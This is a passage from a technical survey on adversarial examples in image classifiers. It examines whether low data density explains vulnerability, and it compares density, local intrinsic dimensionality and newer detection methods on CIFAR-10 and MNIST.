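Local density is uniform within each class, so differences in density can't explain these adversarial examples. The total amount of data still mattered. A simpler network, whose boundary can be written as a formula, became a perfect classifier when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was wrong in hundreds of directions. Training also contributed. When the researchers started this network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 training steps, because training lowered the average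 loss but made the network worse on rare points.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that is almost perfectly robust on the same spheres. The method connects all points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. This connects nearly all pairs on the inner sphere, which are about √2 apart, but not pairs on the outer sphere, which are about 1.84 apart. The classifier relies on this pattern, which a small attack doesn't change.

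Photographs are probably a less extreme case than spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere argument alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice, and the half-space estimates for CIFAR-10 support this. Still, the experiment shows that a shortage of data can make a whole class vulnerable, with its sparse and dense regions equally affected.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

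One way to isolate the effect of density is to compare images that have different r_k but are alike in other respects. We should match the images on something that doesn't depend on the network under attack, such as the distance to the nearest image of another class or how often people disagree about the label. Matching on the network's own margin would hide the effect of density, because an attack within the budget can succeed only if that margin is smaller than the budget. Images with the same network margin are therefore equally vulnerable by definition, even if low density made the margin small.

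Such a comparison could change the conclusion. Suppose, for example, that density has no effect, but attacks succeed on 70% of images close to another class and on 20% of the others.

| Images | Share close to another class | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Dense region | 20% | 30% |
| Sparse region | 70% | 55% |

A histogram would show vulnerability rising clearly with r_k, even though sparse and dense images at the same distance from another class are equally vulnerable. Xiong and colleagues found that most papers on data and robustness examine one property at a time, and that many properties are hard to change without changing others.

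The other way is to add training images only in sparse regions and see whether attacks there become less successful. To tell whether location matters, one would train a second network with the same number of new images in dense regions, and a third with new images near the decision boundary. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) cites several earlier methods that add data near boundaries. The first network should improve most on test images whose r_k has fallen if low density is the cause, but the third should do better if the cause is closeness to another class.

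The closest experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe is by Naseer and co-authors, who generated extra images for the classes they considered low-density. Robustness improved, which shows that targeted data can help. But they had identified those classes by their vulnerability, so the new images could have helped by clarifying the boundary with a similar class rather than by increasing density.

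Most other experiments with extra data add it more broadly. Uesato et al. and Carmon et al. used unlabelled images and predicted their labels with a classifier. In the model with normal noise, enough unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning, and the method also improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. Gowal et al. used generated images, which helped more than cropping existing ones because they were more varied. The leading CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson et al. also relied on generated images, but it was much larger than earlier networks.

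These results are good evidence that too little data causes vulnerability. But an image generator mostly produces common kinds of image, so it may add more images to dense regions than to sparse ones. An overall gain in robust accuracy doesn't show which test images benefited. Researchers could find out by measuring each test image's r_k before and after adding the images, in the feature space of a separate, fixed network, and checking whether attack success fell most for the test images whose r_k fell most. Low local density is a plausible cause of vulnerability in some images, but the trend with r_k is not enough to establish it without such a test.

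### How both claims about sparse regions can be true

Sparse regions can be the best place for a classifier's unavoidable errors because an error there endangers fewer other points. An attack on a given point can also be most likely to succeed in these regions.

Suppose a dataset has 80 points in dense regions and 20 in sparse ones, and every classifier must get five points wrong. One error in a dense region puts six other points within the attacker's reach, while five errors in sparse regions put only three others within reach in total.

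| Location of the errors | Attack success, dense points | Attack success, sparse points | Total error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense region | 30 of 75 (40%) | 0 of 20 | 35% |
| Sparse region | 0 of 80 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 8% |

When the errors are in the sparse region, an attacker can exploit only sparse points, but the classifier is far more robust overall. Attack success can therefore rise with r_k even when a classifier is nearly optimal. This doesn't mean that real networks are nearly optimal, since attacks on them also succeed on many points in dense regions. In high dimensions, the best place for errors may not be sparse, as in the half-space example.

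The two claims have different consequences for where to add data. Suppose attacks succeed on 60% of the sparsest tenth of images and on 30% of the rest, for an average of 33%. Halving the rate among the sparse images would lower the average only to 30%. A much smaller drop among the other images, from 30% to 26%, would lower it slightly more. Adding data in sparse regions makes most sense when rare inputs are themselves important, for example because an attacker can choose which image to start from.

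## Do adversarial examples themselves lie in sparse regions?

The attack success rates in the last two sections depend on the density around the original image. A defender sees only the altered image, and so can measure only the density around that one. How much the two densities can differ depends on the space in which we measure them.

### How far an attack can move r_k

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and s the distance between them. We compare both with the same reference dataset, which doesn't contain x. There are k reference images within r_k(x) of x, and by the triangle inequality each of them is within r_k(x) + s of x′. So r_k(x′) is at most r_k(x) + s. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction, and therefore

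$$|r_k(x') - r_k(x)| \le s$$

This holds for any k and any metric, as long as s and r_k use the same one. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255. The l2 length of the change is then at most 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, so the attack can't change r_k, measured in l2, by more than that.

We can roughly estimate r_50 before the attack. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random images are about 20 apart. If half of the 50,000 training images lie within that distance of a given image, and their number grows with distance as it would on a surface of 13 to 26 dimensions, the fiftieth neighbour is about 12 to 15 away. The attack can therefore change r_50 by at most 11% to 14%. This limit is higher for low-contrast images because their neighbours are closer.

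Most attacks will stay far below this limit. The change would have to point directly away from the neighbours to reach it, but the fine pattern that an attack adds is largely unrelated to the difference between two photographs. If the two are at right angles, a distance of 13 grows only to √(13² + 1.74²), or 13.12, an increase of 0.9%. Halving the density in 20 dimensions would increase r_k by 3.5%.

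The same inequality holds in feature space, with s as the distance the features move, which can be much larger than the change in pixels. A network stretches some directions and shrinks others, and a gradient-based attack is designed to find directions in which a small change to the pixels has a large effect on the output.

Even a large move doesn't have to end in a sparse region. In the earlier example, training has moved one class to +1 and another to −1 along some feature, with the boundary at 0. An attack might start from an image at 0.9.

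| Where the attack ends | Distance to the nearest training image |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (no attack) | 0.1 |
| −0.1, just past the boundary | 0.9 |
| −0.95, among the wrong class | 0.05 |
| −3, far beyond the wrong class | 2 |

### Two versions of the low-density hypothesis

The idea that adversarial examples lie where data are scarce goes back to early research on attacking neural networks. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) credits Szegedy and co-authors with the suggestion that the input space is full of low-probability pockets, so that every image has adversarial examples nearby. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed the testable hypothesis that attacks move images to places where the training distribution has low probability, and that classifiers make mistakes there because they have seen too few similar images. This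 would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same data lack examples in the same regions.

The second, more geometric version is that attacks push images off the low-dimensional surface they lie near. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, describe this as a variant of the low-density idea and attribute it to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. No training image could have come from off the surface, so training does not determine what the network does there.

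Harmless changes also take an image off the surface, which weakens both versions. If the surface has 20 dimensions and the space has 3,072, only about 0.7% of the squared length of a random change lies along the surface. Random noise therefore moves an image off the surface almost as directly as any attack could, but it rarely fools the network.

Sutton and colleagues measured how rarely random changes to an image fool a network. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and found small adversarial changes for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the smallest successful attack, at least one of them worked on only 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times.

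Their explanation is that an image near a fairly flat boundary has to move in one particular direction to cross it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 2% of its length in that direction. This explanation doesn't require the region across the boundary to be sparse.

### Likelihood under a model of images

Song and colleagues tested the low-density hypothesis with PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to each colour value in an image based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image. They trained the network only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then used it to measure the likelihood of images that five methods had altered by up to 8 steps out of 255 per colour value.

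To judge a new image, they counted how many of the N training images have a likelihood no higher than its own. If the count is T, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

For example, an image that is more likely than only 499 of the 50,000 training images has a p-value of 1%. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly, but those of attacked images were much too low, especially for attacks that make larger changes. The shift was smaller for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

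Adversarial examples have low density by this measure, but so do images with random noise. Song and colleagues express likelihood as the number of bits the model needs per colour value, which averages 3.0 for CIFAR-10 test images. An image at 4.5 bits is about 10^1387 times less likely than one at 3.0. Of 10,000 unaltered test images, 175 needed more than 4.5 bits. After random noise of up to 8 steps was added, that number rose to 9,874, but the noise reduced the network's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%.

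This noise has an l2 length of about 1.07, so it would increase an r_50 of 13 by only about 0.3%. PixelCNN is much more sensitive because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Noise breaks that pattern at thousands of places, and each break lowers the likelihood. r_k measures the distance to photographs that are all far away, so a little noise hardly changes it.

Song and colleagues argue that networks happen to resist random noise because of how they are built, and that the training data don't guarantee this resistance. To show this, they describe a classifier that agrees with their network on every image below 4.5 bits and guesses at random on the rest. It would be about 90.6% accurate on ordinary test images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. Low density therefore doesn't determine how a classifier behaves, so something else must explain why real networks cope with one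 kind of unlikely image and fail on another.

They also used the model as a defence, changing each colour value by up to 16 steps to make the image more likely before classifying it. Against their most effective attack, which could change each value by up to 8 steps, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%. Accuracy reached 70% with an adversarially trained network and a version of the defence that leaves likely images unchanged. These results are consistent with the hypothesis, but replacing values with more predictable ones also erases the attacker's pattern, which could help even if density were irrelevant.

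### Kernel density in feature space

Feinman and colleagues measured density in a network's last hidden layer. If the network assigns an image x to class t, their score adds up a bell-shaped kernel over the training images of that class:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here φ(x) is the list of features and σ sets the width of the kernel. Unlike r_k, this score uses labels, so an image that the network classifies as a dog gets a low score if it lies far from the images labelled "dog", even if it is surrounded by images labelled "cat".

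They followed several MNIST digits through an attack that takes many small steps. With each step, the density of the true class fell and that of the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed.

The researchers expected density to detect only some adversarial examples. An altered image has low density if it has left its own class without getting close to the wrong one. But its density can look normal if it ends up very near the wrong class, either in a pocket in that class's data or beside the boundary where both classes are close. The researchers therefore added a second score, which measures how much the network's output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Together, the two scores distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary and noisy images with an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and between 85% and 93% across the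 tests, where guessing would give 50%.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that density is the wrong thing to measure. They propose measuring the local intrinsic dimension instead, usually abbreviated LID. Formally, it describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within r of x, then

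$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

On an m-dimensional surface with constant density, F(r) is proportional to r^m and the LID is m. The usual estimate needs only the distances to the first k neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

The estimate depends on the ratios of the distances, so it stays the same if we double them all. r_k would double, and it doesn't depend on how the closer neighbours are spaced. Four neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate but enough to show how the two measures differ.

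| Distances to four neighbours | r_4 | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 1.4, 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 4.1, 4.5, 5.0, 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The last two rows show the point from the first row after we lift it off a flat surface, by 1 and then by 4. The distances to all its neighbours increase, but the shortest increase by the largest proportion. This makes the distances more alike, and the LID estimate rises faster than r_4. Ma and colleagues give a similar example with two artificial points that have the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

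Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) gave some theoretical support for this in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*. They derived lower and upper bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and showed that the bounds, particularly the lower one, tend to rise with the size of the perturbation. This suggests that LID should be least useful against the smallest attacks. The theorems in the previous section instead consider the LID of the original point as a possible cause of vulnerability.

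Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer of a network and trained a simple classifier to combine the values. They compared this classifier with the kernel density score on five attacks. These are the AUCs for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Many steps, stopping once the label changes | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Fifty steps, whatever happens | 98.7% | 99.8% |
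| Changes to a few chosen pixels | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.4% | 98.9% |

In the example with classes at +1 and −1, an attack that stops just past the boundary ends in a sparse region and should be easy to detect. Yet on CIFAR-10, this kind of attack was one of the hardest to detect. On MNIST, kernel density detected the same attack with an AUC of 98.1%, probably because the MNIST network separated its classes much better (99.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the CIFAR-10 network), so few unaltered digits lay between them. Many unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs probably lie between classes, so an adversarial example there doesn't stand out.

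The fifty-step attack is more like the last row of that example. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the one-step attack, using only the score for how much the network's output varies, and tested it on the fifty-step attack. Its AUC was 2.65%, meaning it almost always rated an ordinary image as more suspicious than an adversarial one, because the network's output varied less on the adversarial images. A kernel density detector trained in the same way still reached 89.7%. The attack seems to have pushed the features well past the boundary, into a region where the output varied little but there were few training images.

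#### What the LID score measures in practice

On CIFAR-10, LID couldn't distinguish adversarial examples from other images in pixel space or in the early layers of the network. The difference appeared only in the late, fully connected layers, and was clearest in the last one. We would expect this if attacks barely change the distances between images in pixel space and the network magnifies the change.

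To save time, Ma and colleagues compared each image with a random sample of 100 others and used the 20 nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the sample holds about ten images of each, and roughly half of the neighbours must come from other classes. The score therefore can't be the dimension of the surface on which a single class lies.

The LID estimate may instead show how tightly an image fits into its predicted class. Suppose that, in the last layer, an image has ten neighbours at a distance of 0.01 and ten at 1. Its LID estimate is about 0.4. If an attack moves the image to a distance of 0.3 from the closer ten, the estimate rises to about 1.7. The distance to the 20th neighbour, r_20, is 1 in both cases, but r_5 grows from 0.01 to 0.3, so a neighbour distance with a small k would also have detected this attack. Ma and colleagues didn't include r_k in their comparison, so we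 don't know how much of LID's advantage over kernel density r_k would share.

A related approach checks the labels of the neighbours instead of their distances. If a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly cats in pixel space and in the early layers but mostly dogs in the last layer, someone may have altered the picture on purpose. The picture may also be an unaltered but ambiguous cat, so the check needs a threshold set on unaltered images.

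### When the attacker knows about the detector

Most of these results come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about a detector can look for a change that fools both by also optimising against the detector's score. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods this way in 2017, and Song and colleagues report that the kernel density detector was among those Carlini and Wagner bypassed.

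Whether an attacker can get past a density detector matters for the low-density hypothesis as well as for security. If the attack succeeds, the altered image is misclassified but has an ordinary density by the detector's measure, so it is an adversarial image outside the sparse regions. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better search might have succeeded.

Ma and colleagues tried to attack their own detector and almost always failed. Soon afterwards, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reported two limitations of LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first concerns attacks that require different levels of confidence in the wrong label. The second is that LID was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network, which an attacker can produce without access to the network under attack.

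Song and colleagues also attacked their complete defence for about ten hours on 100 images, without success. They noted that the gradients vanished in the long chain of steps that alters the image. The attack may have failed because adversarial examples are rare, or only because this way of looking for them doesn't work.

Ma and colleagues reply that their main aim was to describe adversarial examples, and that a real defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. Song and colleagues respond that two separately trained models are harder to fool than one, because a change that makes an image more likely will seldom also make the classifier err. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks.

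Gilmer and colleagues also found adversarial examples in regions of ordinary density on uniform spheres, and Madan and colleagues found them in such regions among computer-generated pictures. So adversarial examples often lie in low-density regions, at least in feature space and under image models, but low density isn't part of what makes them adversarial.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LID, mostly as a baseline. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists it as an existing detector and tests a new one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four attacks from 2014 to 2017. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies geometric detection to models that combine images and text, and cites the work on LID.

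*GradID* (2025) examines the intrinsic dimension of a network's gradients, which describe how its loss responds to small changes. The paper predicts that this dimension is lower for adversarial examples, whereas Ma and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of features is higher. These claims are compatible because they concern different quantities, so a statement that adversarial examples have a high intrinsic dimension needs to specify what the dimension describes.

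*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim, that its detection method has mathematical guarantees. It describes earlier detectors as rules of thumb that adaptive attackers routinely bypass. The method compares an image's neighbours in an ordinary feature space, where an attack moves the image towards the wrong class, with its neighbours in a space of pixel values rounded to prime numbers. For example, the method turns a value of 0.38 into 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret key decides whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

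An attack should change the neighbourhood a lot in the first space and little in the second. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within one group of points with that within another, even if the groups lie in different spaces. The detector computes this distance for the nearest neighbours and for the centres of large clusters, and passes six resulting numbers to a classifier.

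On CIFAR-10, the method distinguished attacked images from clean ones with more than 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 fixed attacks, and with 85.7% accuracy for the other, blurring. When the attacker knew the method but not the secret key, accuracy on three datasets was between 84% and 90%. Even with the higher accuracy, the detector would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags about 2% of clean images, it will raise about 20 false alarms for each attack.

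The theorem guarantees that the mismatch differs between clean and attacked images by at least τ. This bound grows with the number of dimensions and the square of the attack's size, and shrinks with the square of the radius of the clean neighbourhood. When the effect of the radius outweighs that of the dimensions and attack size, τ is set to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees a difference. The proof also makes assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and Kaul and colleagues say that it applies only locally.

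It is also unclear how much the secret key contributes. With four decimal digits, a setting the researchers discuss, rounding moves each value by less than 0.004 and a whole CIFAR-10 image by at most about 0.2 in l2. By the triangle inequality, distances to the neighbours then barely depend on the key, so an attacker without it might be able to use ordinary pixel distances instead. Kaul and colleagues let their attacker average over possible keys, but attacks by other researchers would be a better test.
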